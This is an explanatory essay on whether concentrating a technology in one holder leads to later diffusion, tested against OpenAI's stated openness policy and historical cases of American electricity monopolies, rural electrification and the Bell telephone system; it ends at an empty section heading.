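# Historical cases where centralization was justified as a path to later diffusion

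## The claim that a capability must be concentrated before it can be shared

People who control a new technology, or hope to, have often argued that one body must control it at first so that everyone can have it later. Utility owners made this argument about electric power and telephones, governments made it about medicines in short supply, and AI companies make it now. The *holder* of a capability is the body that controls it, such as a firm, a state or a consortium. *Diffusion* is the capability's spread beyond its holder, and *release* is the step by which the holder gives up exclusive control, by choice or under compulsion.

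Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI laboratory OpenAI, made this argument in a 2016 email to Elon Musk, then one of its funders. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer to being built. Everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he said, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He argued that if OpenAI published everything, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could build a dangerous system, though he added that sharing everything would help with recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup", which Fortune (2024) took as approval. OpenAI (2024) published the email after Musk sued, complaining that the company had become a closed subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name. A jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026).

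The argument has three premises:

1. Concentration is necessary now. Without a single holder, or very few, the capability will arrive late, or cost too much, or do harm.
2. Someone will release the capability later. This may be the holder, or a court or legislature that forces the holder's hand.
3. Release will still be possible when the time comes.

Sutskever gave a reason for concentrating, expressed the later sharing as a "should", and did not discuss whether anything might prevent it. That is a common pattern. Yet willingness to release and ability to release can come apart. A holder may sincerely want to let go and find that its customers cannot switch, or that nobody outside its own workforce understands the machinery. (Why holders so often do not want to let go is a separate matter, with theories of its own.)

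The argument needs all three premises, so moderate doubt about each adds up. Someone who gives the first premise a probability of 0.8, and each later premise 0.8 if the earlier ones hold, should give all three together a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If only the premise that concentration is necessary holds, concentration may still be worthwhile, because a capability held by a few can be better than no capability. But its defenders must then justify it without counting the benefits of later sharing.

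### Cheaper supply from one source

Defenders of concentration have usually given one of four reasons: scale lowers costs, a single connected network is valuable, a scarce supply must be rationed, or safety or quality must be controlled. The argument from scale has the most developed theory.

It rests on the idea of a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve at lower total cost than two or more. The economist John R. Morris, writing in IAEE Energy Forum (2020), traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who in 1848 applied the term to gas and water, and to Alfred Marshall, who in 1890 wrote of "indivisible industries". Economists now have several definitions, which Joskow (2005), in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*, surveys. The simplest case takes one line of algebra:

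C(q) = F + cq

The total cost of making q units is C(q) = F + cq, where F is a fixed cost that the supplier pays before making anything (such as for a power station or cables under the street) and c is the extra cost of each unit. Average cost, C(q)/q = F/q + c, falls as q rises because the supplier spreads F over more units.

Suppose the fixed cost F is 100, each unit costs a further c = 1 to make, and buyers want 100 units. One supplier spends 100 + 100 = 200, an average of 2 per unit. Two suppliers making 50 units each spend 100 + 50 = 150 apiece, or 300 in total, an average of 3 per unit. The extra 100 is the second supplier's fixed cost, which pays for a second set of cables down the same street.

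The saving from having one supplier depends on the size of the market. If buyers want 10,000 units, the average cost is 1.01 with one supplier and 1.02 with two equal suppliers. This is still a natural monopoly by the definition, but the saving has shrunk from a third to about one percent. The argument from scale is therefore strongest when a capability is new and has few customers, which is when people tend to make it. It weakens as the number of customers grows, unless F grows as well.

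In AI, the fixed cost F has grown. OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million; by early 2017, according to the company's account, they expected to need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the same cost pattern as the equation above, with large investments up front and small costs per query, and concludes that a few companies will probably dominate. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) forecasts nearly the opposite, with several providers selling at close to commodity prices and most of the value going to users. Both forecasts are consistent with the equation, but they differ on how large the fixed cost will be relative to the market and whether a supplier that has paid it can keep others out. The 2026 paper's comparison with the electricity grid is also less reassuring than it looks, because utilities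 in the United States had exclusive territories long before other suppliers gained open access to the wires.

Cheaper production does not by itself lower the price. Suppose buyers will take the 100 units at any price up to 5. A sole supplier free to set its price charges 5, collects 500 and keeps 300 after costs. Two suppliers spend 100 more because they duplicate plant, but if competition holds the price at 3, they collect 300 and keep nothing after costs. Buyers then pay 200 less than they would pay the sole supplier, despite the wasted 100.

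Such rivalry may not last. Once both suppliers have paid their fixed costs, each gains by winning a customer at any price above 1, but at prices between 1 and 3 both lose money overall until one leaves or they merge. *1898's Historic Speech*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, quotes an 1898 speech in which Samuel Insull, the Chicago electricity magnate, argued that this kind of competition "frightens the investor". He proposed exclusive territories with public control of prices.

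Harold Demsetz, an American economist, thought the second half of that bargain did not follow from the first. In "Why Regulate Utilities?" (1968), he argued that suppliers can compete for the right to be the monopolist. A city invites bids for an exclusive contract and awards it to the supplier that offers to charge the lowest price. In the example, where a price of 2 just covers the winner's costs, a bid of 5 loses to a bid of 4, and the undercutting continues down to 2. The city gets one set of cables and a competitive price. Edwin Chadwick, a Victorian reformer, had described much the same scheme in 1859 as competition "for the field". In a memorial lecture reported by Econlib, Joskow took the basic insight to be that a natural monopoly in production does not mean the government needs to set the price.

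This is a good reply, but it has two weaknesses here. First, a utility's investment is useless anywhere else, and Morris points out that buyers can exploit this by forcing the price down once the supplier has spent the money. A sensible bidder will therefore ask for a long contract. That delays the next auction, and by then the incumbent owns the cables and knows the costs better than any challenger. Second, an auction needs at least two bidders who know how to do the job. A new capability may have only one, since a single firm may hold all the patents and employ all the engineers. Demsetz's remedy works best when know-how has already spread, so anyone who uses it to defend early concentration has to explain where the rival bidders will come from.

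### Connection, scarcity and safety

A telephone is worth more when more people have one. Economists call this a network effect. *Network Effects* (Romero, 2018) gives the standard definition, due to Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, that the benefit a user gets from a good rises with the number of other users. A network of 100 telephones allows 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of people to talk. Splitting it into two unconnected networks of 50 leaves only 2,450 pairs. Theodore Vail of AT&T had this kind of loss in mind with his slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service".

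The count of pairs overstates the network's value, because most pairs never want to talk. Romero notes that there is little empirical support for Metcalfe's law, the rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its users, and that networks can become congested. More seriously, users need one connected network, but it can have several owners. If two companies connect each other's calls, their customers can still form all 4,950 pairs. Anyone who defends a single owner on this ground must show that separate owners could not or would not connect, or would do it badly. The network effects that made concentration attractive at the start can also work against later release. Romero describes lock-in, in which one standard becomes so dominant that users find it very hard to leave, and its producer may then exercise monopoly power.

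Scarcity is another argument for centralization. When there is too little of something for everyone, an open market gives it to those who can pay most, while a central allocator can rank claims by need. This argument is often persuasive for a new medicine. But it justifies centralizing only allocation, since one allocator can distribute what many factories make. If the holder of a capability also limits who can manufacture, it may prolong the shortage it cites.

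Sutskever's reason was safety. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives a more concrete example, an AI system for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using the system, but anyone could use it to find new toxins. The paper suggests that a designated user might run it in a controlled setting while the resulting medicines go to everyone who needs them. For less dangerous systems, the paper describes staged release, in which a developer releases successively more powerful versions and watches how people use each one before releasing the next.

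All this assumes that the holder can keep others from getting the capability. Seger and colleagues report two cases from AI where restriction quickly failed. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that cloned artistic styles, and one person reproduced it in 11 days. Meta gave the trained parameters of its LLaMA language model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, and a week later they were circulating publicly. These cases show that a holder's stated policy is poor evidence of who has the capability, though they don't show that restriction always fails, particularly where copying takes rare equipment as well as a file.

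The reasons for concentrating a capability also stop applying in different ways. A shortage ends when supply meets demand, and outsiders can usually see when that happens. The savings from scale shrink as the market grows, and an accountant can estimate them. Safety has no comparable measure, so somebody has to judge when release has become safe enough, and that is often the holder, who has other reasons to wait.

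### Three forms of diffusion

Defenders and critics of a monopoly can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it "shared" the technology, because they mean different things by sharing. Diffusion takes at least three forms.

Diffusion of use means that more people can get the service or product at a price they can pay. The usual measures are the share of households that have it and its price after inflation, preferably compared with wages. Both are needed because prices can fall while some farms still have no line, and a large share of households can have service even if poor families barely manage the bills.

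Diffusion of know-how means that others learn to make the thing themselves and are legally free to do so. It can be measured by counting independent producers, but a factory that must buy its key component from the holder is closer to a branch of the holder's business. Downloadable AI models are hard to classify. Stability AI let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and run it on a home computer. Users don't need the company's servers and can learn a good deal by studying the model, but few of them could train a comparable one from scratch.

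Diffusion of control means that others gain a say in how the holder runs, prices or develops the capability. Its measures are votes and ownership, such as who appoints the board, who can overrule a price and how many shares carry a vote. A household may have had electric light for forty years without having any say over the company that supplies it.

Seger and colleagues make similar distinctions for AI, separating the spread of use, development, governance and profits. Profits do not fit neatly into the three forms above, since a tax on AI companies that paid for a basic income would spread money without spreading use, know-how or control. Seger and colleagues also point out that the forms can conflict. If the public gains a real say over a dangerous system, it may choose to restrict access, so that control spreads but use and know-how do not.

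In his email, Sutskever promised diffusion of use, since everyone was to have the fruits, but expressly held back know-how. He did not mention control by outsiders, although OpenAI later said it had refused Musk's terms because no individual should have absolute control over the company. Critics who complain that OpenAI did not publish its methods are therefore holding it to a promise that Sutskever, at least, declined to make. The hundreds of millions of people using the free version are evidence that use has spread, but not that know-how or control has.

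### Two problems of inference

Historical records can show that one holder controlled a technology and that many people later had it, but they can't directly show that the control helped, because nobody observes what would have happened without it. Suppose half of all households have some service 30 years after a monopoly begins. If competing suppliers would have taken 45 years to reach that point, the monopoly sped up adoption by 15 years, and if they would have taken 20, it delayed adoption by 10, but the records would be the same either way.

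Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing towns or countries that concentrated a capability with others that did not, looking for a sudden change when a patent expired, or checking the earlier trend. American electricity shows why the earlier trend matters. Morris reports that electricity cost about $3 per kilowatt-hour in today's money when it was new and about $0.38 by 1909, in a period when cities often licensed more than one system. States had begun regulating exclusive territories only in 1908. Any estimate of how much regulated monopoly lowered prices after that has to allow for the decline already under way. It is hard to say how much to allow, since the easiest improvements may have come first.

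The other problem is that people tend to remember the monopolies that ended well, partly because widely used technologies keep attracting interest in their history, whereas a technology withheld until it was obsolete leaves little to write about. Suppose 5 of 20 concentrated technologies eventually spread. If historians write up all 5 successes but only 3 of the 15 failures, a reader will find 5 successes in 8 cases and put the success rate at 63 percent, when it is 25 percent. This selection bias can also run the other way, since a monopoly that ends in a famous antitrust trial is memorable too. But people who want to justify a new concentration choose their own precedents, and they seldom cite monopolies that ended in such trials.

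If a promise to share a capability later has no date, no case can count against the argument for concentrating it first, because any technology that has not yet spread can be called early. The standard precedents, such as electric power, the telephone, the transistor and the polio vaccine, all spread eventually. They are useful for studying how release came about, how long it took and who had to wait. But they are nearly useless as evidence of how often holders' promises come true, because nobody would have picked them as precedents if they had not spread.

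## How electricity monopolies cut costs and whom they left out

Samuel Insull came to the United States from England in 1881 as Thomas Edison's private secretary, and in 1892 he took over the small Chicago Edison Company. In June 1898, as president of the industry's trade body, the National Electric Light Association, he told his fellow executives that public authorities should control their prices, an idea most of them disliked.

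Insull's argument, reprinted in *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley 2010), began with interest, which is an electric company's largest cost because the company invests a great deal and sells comparatively little each year. Lenders who fear a price war charge every competitor more, he said, and because the competitors always merge in the end, customers keep paying for the expensive loans and the duplicate plant. He proposed that a company receive an exclusive territory and, in return, let an official body set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. He expected a safer territory to lower the company's interest, and therefore its prices.

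Insull also wanted to prevent city ownership, which was gaining support. He argued that a government could control a private company but could hardly control itself, since reforming a city department meant voting out the party in power.

Insull's monopoly began with control of know-how through patents, without waiting for legislation, and the legal theory came afterwards. According to *The electric city*, a history of power in Chicago (Platt, 1991), Insull asked General Electric in 1892 to sell no generating machinery to anyone else in the county. General Electric held nearly all the important patents that Westinghouse did not, so a new company could obtain a licence from the city council and still have no generating machinery. When councillors created a company on paper to sell to him at a high price, they had to accept a nominal sum. Between 1892 and 1898, Chicago Edison also bought 15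 local companies and plants for $2.7 million. Almost half of that paid for goodwill, and Insull scrapped most of the equipment.

### Keeping the plant busy

An electric company in the 1890s had to generate power at the moment customers wanted it, because batteries were expensive and inefficient, whereas a gas company could fill its storage tanks overnight. The electric company therefore needed enough generating equipment for the busiest minutes of a winter evening. Much of that equipment stood idle for the rest of the day, but the company still had to pay interest on the money it had borrowed to buy it.

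Engineers measure this with the *load factor*, the average load divided by the peak load. A company whose customers use 40 kilowatts on average and 100 at the peak has a load factor of 40 percent. If interest and depreciation come to $20 a year for each kilowatt of plant, then at a load factor of 40 percent each kilowatt of plant produces 0.4 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 3,504 kilowatt-hours a year, at a capital cost of 0.57 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 60 percent it produces 5,256 kilowatt-hours, and the capital cost falls to 0.38 cents per kilowatt-hour, a third less.

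In *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution*, an address at Yale, Insull (1916) put his company's load factor at 40 or 41 percent and estimated that the company was doing 46 percent of the possible business in Chicago. With all of it, he said, the load factor would be 50 to 60 percent, and the capital cost of each unit would fall by about a third. A saving that large would require a load factor of about 60 percent, since at 50 percent the cost would fall by a fifth.

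The load factor improves when customers who use power at different times share a plant, even if none of them changes their habits. The *diversity factor* is the sum of customers' separate peaks divided by their combined peak. Suppose a group of offices uses 100 kilowatts at five o'clock and 40 at seven, while a group of flats uses 40 at five and 100 at seven. Separate plants would need 200 kilowatts of capacity in total, but one shared plant needs 140, so the diversity factor is 200/140, or 1.43. If each group averages 30 kilowatts over the day, its own load factor is 30 percent, while the shared plant's is 60/140, or 43 percent.

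Chicago's customers did differ in roughly this way. Platt reports that household lighting peaked about two hours after commercial demand, which was highest between 5:00 and 5:30 on winter afternoons. Households also differed from each other. In about 1910 Insull's staff surveyed a block of new flats, 175 of which had electricity, and found that their separate peaks added up to about 3.2 times the most that the block ever drew at once. For the whole country, Insull estimated in his Yale address that separate users would need 68 to 70 million horsepower of plant and a set of central systems only 47 million, a diversity factor of nearly 1.5. (Enthusiasts for a "computer utility" would later make a similar case for sharing one large machine.)

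Insull also changed his prices to fill the idle hours. From 1897 he tested a British meter that recorded each customer's peak as well as total use. He could then charge a higher rate to cover the customer's share of the plant and a much lower one for any further use. He offered ice companies cheap power at night. To increase daytime use, his salesmen drove a truck piled with ten thousand electric irons around the residential districts and lent the irons free for six months to households that signed up. In 1902 he began selling to streetcar and elevated railway companies at very low rates, and by 1909 they took almost twice as much power as all his other customers together.

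The streetcar contracts complicate Insull's argument for a single organization. They show that pooling requires a shared plant, but that separate companies can share one under contract. In his Yale address, Insull described a city whose load peaked in the afternoon and a surrounding territory whose load peaked in the morning, and calculated that combining their generation would save six to seven million dollars. Two companies could have captured much of that saving by trading power across the boundary. They would have had to agree on a price and trust each other to deliver, which is a real difficulty but a smaller one than Insull described.

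Insull said his company had once sold two kilowatt-hours a year for each dollar of investment and now sold thirteen. At 6 percent interest, the interest cost of a kilowatt-hour would have fallen from 3 cents to less than half a cent. This was partly because the company used its plant better, but also because steam turbines had replaced piston engines and large railway customers needed far less wire per unit of electricity than a street of houses. Adding customers to existing mains also helped. In a lecture, *The Development Of The Central Station Part 3*, Insull explained that a new system normally laid mains with room for many more customers than it had, so interest per unit of peak output fell as they joined.

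### Prices and households in the cities

Chicago's customers got some of the savings. Platt reports that the new two-part charge cut the average household price in 1898 from 19.5 to 13.33 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that the price fell by nearly another quarter over the following decade. In 1908 *Chicago's Fisk Street Station*, an article in the trade journal Western Electrician, called the company's growth one of the best examples of public benefit from "the centralized control of a great public utility".

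National figures moved the same way. Bradley's *The Origins of Political Electricity* (1996) puts the average price per kilowatt-hour across all types of customer at 3.36 cents in 1902, 2.89 in 1907, 2.48 in 1912 and 1.97 in 1917. Output rose from 4.5 million megawatt-hours around the turn of the century to 17.2 million in 1910.

Households benefited more slowly than these prices suggest. Chicago had 31,132 residential customers in 1908. According to Platt, 16 to 18 percent of the city's families had electricity by 1912, twenty years after Insull arrived and fourteen after he had bought most of his rivals. A typical flat with electricity burned only five to seven bulbs for about two hours in the evening, and many families kept gas in the bedrooms and halls. The number of residential customers then doubled to nearly 200,000 in 1916, and more than a third of households had service by the time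 the United States entered the First World War.

Unusually, Insull had set a deadline for wider access. In a lecture at Purdue University in May 1898, he predicted that in far less than twenty years electricity would be "within the reach of the smallest householder and the poorest citizen". Access did widen, but more slowly than he predicted, at least if "within the reach" means that the poorest citizens would have electricity. City dwellers came close to universal service only in the 1930s. MinnPost (2017) reports that 90 percent of them had electricity in 1935, almost four decades after the prediction.

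The early price cuts in Chicago are hard to credit to regulated monopoly, because Illinois had no state commission until 1914. Until then Insull had a private near-monopoly, though according to Bradley some 45 firms still held the legal right to sell electricity in the city in 1907. He also competed with gas, which lit most homes, and with the generators that large buildings could run for themselves. He estimated that even in 1916 these private plants had 264,500 kilowatts of load, compared with his company's 338,000. He thought regulators might one day order the owners to stop running them.

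A related objection in Giberson's *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities* is that Insull cut costs and prices throughout his career, both as a competitor and as a monopolist. This is persuasive evidence that he didn't need legal protection, but weaker evidence that he didn't need size, since the turbines and the citywide network came after he had bought out his rivals. The most likely reading of the Chicago record is that scale lowered costs, and that competition from gas and private generators forced Insull to pass a good part of the saving on to customers.

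### Whether state regulation helped customers

Massachusetts had regulated electric companies since 1887, but the idea spread only after 1907. That year a committee of the trade association, with Insull at its head, warned members that private companies could survive only if regulation replaced competition, because the waste of competition would drive the public to city ownership. The economist John Commons, who had worked with Insull on another report that year, drafted Wisconsin's law, and other states copied it. By Bradley's count there were 33 state commissions with power over electricity by 1915, including the District of Columbia's. (Some histories say 45 at about that date, but Bradley lists them by name and year.)

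Historians agree that Insull wanted state regulation but disagree about why. McDonald (1958), in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*, portrays him as a realist with an unmatched record of public service who saw that a natural monopoly had to accept public control. Bradley, who favours free markets, sees an established company looking for protection from new ones. The results matter more here than the motives, and economists have two main accounts of them. In the *capture* account, companies used the commissions to keep out rivals and raise prices. In the *contract* account, state commissions made investment safer because they were steadier than city councils, which might force prices down once a company had sunk its money in cables.

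The best-known evidence for regulatory capture comes from a 1978 study by the economist Gregg Jarrell. According to IAEE Energy Forum, he associated state regulation with 25 percent higher average prices and 40 percent higher average profits. George Stigler and Claire Friedland had already questioned in 1962 whether regulation lowered prices. The national average price was falling throughout these years, so Jarrell's increase must mean that prices were higher than they would have been without regulation, and prices in regulated states may still have fallen.

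A rise in prices and profits could fit either capture or contract. If rivals in a city had been selling below full cost, as companies that have already paid for their plants can do for a while, prices and profits would have had to rise for anyone to keep investing. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether profits went from poor to normal or from normal to excessive, and whether companies then built more.

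A rough calculation can test Insull's claim about interest. At Chicago's thirteen kilowatt-hours per dollar of investment, cutting the interest rate by two percentage points saves 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If regulation had raised the 1917 average price by 25 percent, customers would have paid about 0.4 cents more per kilowatt-hour. On these numbers, customers of a mature system lose money. But for a young system selling only two kilowatt-hours per dollar of investment, the same interest rate cut saves one cent per kilowatt-hour, and customers could gain substantially if the commission made the company pass the saving on. Insull's case for protection was strong for new systems and weakened as they grew, but the exclusive territories had no end date.

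Later evidence suggests that private companies in towns did not charge much more than public ones. Kitchens and Jaworski, in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, compared over 15,000 markets and found only a slight gap between public and private prices in 1935, and almost none by 1940. They argue that the possibility of a change in ownership kept prices in check. The possibility of city ownership, which Insull campaigned against, may therefore have helped to restrain prices, a task he assigned to the commissions. However, the comparison covers only places that had electricity.

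### The holding companies

State commissions regulated the local companies that sold electricity, but by the 1920s the people in charge were often at *holding companies*, which own shares in other companies. By stacking several holding companies on top of one another, a few investors could control a large amount of utility equipment with little money.

Suppose a local utility has $100 million of plant, financed with $60 million of bonds and $40 million of voting shares. A holding company can control it by buying just over half the shares, for about $20 million. If the holding company raises half of that money by selling its own bonds and the rest by selling voting shares, whoever owns just over $5 million of those shares controls the whole $100 million. Adding another holding company on top would further reduce the investment needed for control.

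The same structure magnifies losses. If the utility earns $6 million and pays $3 million in interest on its 5 percent bonds, $3 million remains for shareholders. The holding company receives half of that, or $1.5 million. It pays $0.5 million to its own bondholders and keeps $1 million. If the utility's earnings fall by a third, to $4 million, the holding company receives only $0.5 million and has nothing left after interest, although the utility is still profitable.

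According to the University of Texas Energy Institute's *The History and Evolution of the U.S. Electricity Industry*, eight holding companies controlled three-quarters of the investor-owned utilities by 1932, and most of their operations escaped state regulation because they crossed state lines. Insull's businesses reached into 32 states. In PBS's *Interview with Loyola University Professor Harold Platt for Program Two*, Platt describes how Insull sold shares door to door to his own customers, using a sales force he had built to sell war bonds. These sales spread ownership widely, but the pyramid of holding companies left the deciding votes with a few people at the top.

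After the crash of 1929, Insull spent much of his own fortune trying to hold up the share price. According to the Corporation for National Research Initiatives, his group accounted for one-eighth of the nation's power in 1931, and its failure hit over a million investors. The federal government prosecuted him for mail fraud, but a jury acquitted him. Congress then passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which put the holding companies under federal supervision and led to the breakup of most of the large pyramids. The bargain of 1898 had offered the companies protection in exchange for public control. For a decade or more they kept the protection while much of the control lapsed, and Congress restored it only after a financial disaster.

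### Beyond the edge of town

In 1935, when 90 percent of city residents had electricity, fewer than 11 percent of American farms did. MinnPost reports that farms usually paid 10 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for lighting, close to what Chicago households had paid around 1900.

Pooling explains much of the difference. It reduces the generating plant needed, because customers whose demand peaks at different times can share a turbine. But it doesn't reduce the wire needed to reach a farm, which is the main expense on a country road. Insull's national plan of 1916 covered most of the settled United States but explicitly left out "the purely agricultural country". He connected about 300 farms around his own estate north of Chicago and wrote papers to prove that rural service was profitable. In the PBS interview, Platt suspects Insull of manipulating the accounts and points out that these farms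 were the country estates of very rich people.

The federal government took up the problem in the 1930s. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that Congress created in 1933, built dams and sold much of their power through distributors owned by towns or by their own customers. The Rural Electrification Administration, or REA, which President Roosevelt set up in May 1935, lent money for power lines. According to Kitchens and Fishback's *Flip the Switch* (2013), the REA offered 25-year loans at between 2.69 and 3 percent, when borrowers would usually have paid 6 percent. Its engineers also cut the cost of lines from $2,000 to $850 a mile by doubling the distance between poles and removing bulky hardware.

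A typical REA project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers, or 3.2 customers a mile. At the old cost of $2,000 a mile, each customer would have needed $625 of line, and interest at 6 percent would have come to $37.50 a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a farm would have had to buy 375 kilowatt-hours a year to cover the interest alone, with nothing left to pay for the power itself. Six 50-watt bulbs burning two hours a night use about 220 kilowatt-hours a year. Under the REA, the construction cost and the interest rate each fell by roughly half, so the line cost $287.50 per customer and annual interest at 3 percent was $8.63.

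Private companies could have borrowed on these terms too, but many did not apply because the REA insisted on low prices and they expected to lose money. Nine-tenths of the loans went to cooperatives, nonprofit companies owned by their customers. Some of the private companies then tried to stop cooperatives from forming. Kitchens and Fishback report that these companies sent representatives to farmers' meetings to ask loaded questions about what members would owe if the cooperative failed. A member risked only a five-dollar fee, but the questions delayed some cooperatives and prevented others, partly because many farmers remembered the dairy cooperatives that had failed in the 1920s.

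Most cooperatives still had to buy their power wholesale, and it made up about three-quarters of their payments. A difference of a fraction of a cent could make a project unworkable, so the REA rejected applicants who could not get a good price. If nobody would sell at about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the REA could lend the cooperative the money for a diesel generating station, which gave it a strong position in bargaining with suppliers. Only 3.7 percent of its loans went to generating plants, but a supplier that held out for a higher price could still lose the sale.

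Besides electricity, the cooperatives gave farmers know-how, at least in distribution, and a kind of control that Insull's customer-shareholders never had. The REA trained the cooperatives' managers and bookkeepers, supplied standard designs and contracts, and wrote a model law that 23 states had passed by 1940. Members owned their cooperative, and those states exempted it from their utility commissions on the ground that it regulated itself. Large-scale generation mostly stayed with its existing owners.

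By 1940 REA loans had paid for over 250,000 miles of line and connected more than 956,000 farms, more than had been connected in the previous 53 years. The country had about six million farms, so most were still unconnected. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that more than 90 percent of farms had electricity by 1950, though that date may be a few years early. *Load Characteristics of Southeastern Iowa Farms Using Electric Ranges* (Altman and Jebe 1955) starts from the fact that most farms by then had power from central stations. Farms reached urban levels of electrification some fifteen to twenty years after the cities did.

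The share of farms with electricity rose from 3.2 percent in 1925 to 10 percent in 1930, then barely moved for five years. If the companies had been left to continue at the pace of the late 1920s, the share would have reached 90 percent in the 1990s. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because new technologies usually spread faster once they are familiar and the Depression would have ended. But it suggests that at least the remoter farms would have waited decades longer.

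### What electricity did for farms

Kitchens and Fishback followed American counties through the 1930s to test whether those that received more REA loan money did better than their own earlier record would predict. The REA preferred projects near existing power lines, which were cheaper and more likely to repay, so a simple comparison might attribute to the loans advantages those places already had. Kitchens and Fishback therefore controlled for each county's distance from the grid in 1935. They also found that the loans of 1935 to 1940 were not associated with changes in the 1920s, before the REA existed, which makes it less likely that the REA had simply picked counties that were already improving.

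The loans raised crop output per farm and per acre. They also slowed the decline in the number of farms and in the value of farm land and buildings during the depression, and these avoided losses were much of the benefit. The loans had little effect on the rest of the local economy. Electric pumps watered crops and animals, and cooled tanks kept milk from spoiling. The REA estimated that running water would save a family of five over 300 hours a year of fetching water.

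Farmland values also rose in counties where a new large power plant brought the grid closer, compared with counties that had started out similar. The implied benefit was roughly $50,000 per farm in 1990 dollars, while a mile of line had cost between $7,200 and $16,000. At the typical REA project's 2.4 farms per mile, the gain would have been about $120,000 per mile, at least seven times the cost of the line. Not everyone in these counties gained, however. Local population and employment grew more slowly, apparently because higher farmland prices limited suburban growth.

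The companies may have had sound business reasons for refusing to build. A line could raise the value of a farm's land by far more than the line cost, but the power company received none of that gain, and it had to borrow at higher rates. The companies' fear that farmers would not pay proved wrong, at least for the farms the REA selected. In 1960 fewer than 1 percent of its loans were more than 30 days behind. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that the low interest amounted to a subsidy of 18 to 26 percent of the loans' value at the time they were made, and that the final cost to taxpayers was fairly low because almost everyone repaid.

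The wires are still expensive. According to the cooperatives' national association, cooperatives maintained 42 percent of the country's distribution lines in 2013 and delivered 11 percent of its electricity. They therefore needed nearly six times as much line per unit of electricity as other utilities.

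## The American telephone monopoly and the promise of universal service

Theodore Vail became president of AT&T, the parent company of the Bell telephone system, in 1907, and he made much the same case for telephones that Insull had made for electricity. He wanted one company to run the whole national network, and in return he accepted public regulation of its prices. His slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". AT&T's defenders later took "universal service" to mean an affordable telephone in every home and credited the monopoly with providing it. If they are right, the telephone is a strong precedent for concentrating a technology to spread it.

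Vail meant something narrower by "universal service". In *Universal Service in Telephone History*, Mueller (1994) traces the phrase through AT&T's annual reports from 1907 to 1914 and finds that Vail's main complaint was that telephone users could not all call one another. In the 1910 report, Vail wrote that the system should be "universal, interdependent and intercommunicating", so that any subscriber could reach any other, a promise he could have kept with only a tenth of households on the network.

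The same report also used broader language, saying that some sort of connection should be "within the reach of all". Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, treat this as a real commitment to serve every American, while Mueller thinks it too vague to count as one. Vail's instructions to his own managers support Mueller's reading. In February 1908 he urged the Bell operating companies to license independent companies to serve territory that was "more or less unremunerative". He was content for other companies to serve farms, provided they joined his network rather than a rival's.

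### Two telephones on the wall

Until the 1890s nobody in the United States could legally make a telephone without the Bell company's permission, because the courts had read Alexander Graham Bell's patents broadly. The company used its monopoly to build a service for city businesses, modelled on the telegraph. In 1895 the country had 252,000 telephones, about one for every 275 people, and 90 percent of them belonged to businesses. Rural areas had 62 percent of the population but only 3 percent of the telephones. A Bell subscriber in Quincy, Illinois, could call Peoria, 132 miles away, or Chicago, but had no line to the rest of the county.

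The basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies entered the business. They started in the small towns and farming districts that Bell had ignored, then moved into the cities Bell served. By 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones, and more than half of the cities with over 5,000 people had two competing systems.

The rival systems did not connect. Bell refused to carry the independents' calls, and the courts did not force it to. By 1898 the independents had stopped asking, because they controlled the only lines to many small towns and thought they could beat Bell. *The Telephone War* (Mueller, 1989) gives the example of Louisville, Kentucky, where in 1914 a Bell subscriber could call the nearby town of Jeffersontown but not Lanesville, which had only an independent exchange. A business that wanted calls from all its customers had to keep two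 telephones, one for each system.

In a typical city with two evenly matched telephone systems, about 12 percent of users subscribed to both. Among 100 users, that would leave 44 on each system alone and 12 on both. The 44 × 44 = 1,936 pairs split between the two systems could not call each other, but the other 3,014 of the 4,950 possible pairs could. The duplicate subscriptions raise the share of pairs who can talk from 49 percent to 61 percent. The split probably blocked a smaller share of the calls people wanted to make, since most duplicate subscribers were businesses, which many people wanted to call, and neighbours tended to choose the same system. Janson and Yoo report that a customer who subscribed to both could usually reach five to ten times as many people as under the old monopoly, and paid less for the two subscriptions than one had cost under the monopoly.

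Mueller claims that telephone companies' refusal to connect their networks helped the telephone spread. If two companies connect their networks, a farmer who joins either one can be reached from both, so neither company gains much by signing him up first. If they don't connect, each new subscriber gives one network an advantage over its rival. Both companies then have a reason to reach new towns quickly and charge little for joining, even where the lines lose money.

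The companies behaved much as this theory predicts. The average monthly price of local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900. Many farmers had built their own lines, and Bell offered to connect them for $2 a year when the independents were asking $10. In 1909 a Bell representative in the Southwest complained that Bell had spent ten years "building exchanges and toll lines that we ought not to have constructed", except to make its service more valuable than its rival's.

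By 1920 the United States had 13.4 million telephones. If the number had kept growing at 5 percent a year, as it did late in the Bell monopoly, there would have been about 850,000. Nearly 39 percent of farms had a telephone, a higher share than among all households, and in Iowa 86 percent of farms did. In 1912 the United States had 8.8 telephones per 100 people, while Europe, where competing systems were rare, had 0.7.

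These figures are strong evidence that the end of Bell's monopoly spread the telephone. They are weaker evidence that keeping the networks separate helped, because there was no comparable country where rival companies competed over connected networks. The end of the patents would have made equipment cheaper whether or not the networks were connected, and Americans were richer than most Europeans. Farmers had also set up more than 17,000 small systems by 1907, and many presumably wanted to talk to their neighbours and cared little which network was winning.

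### How the rivals became one system

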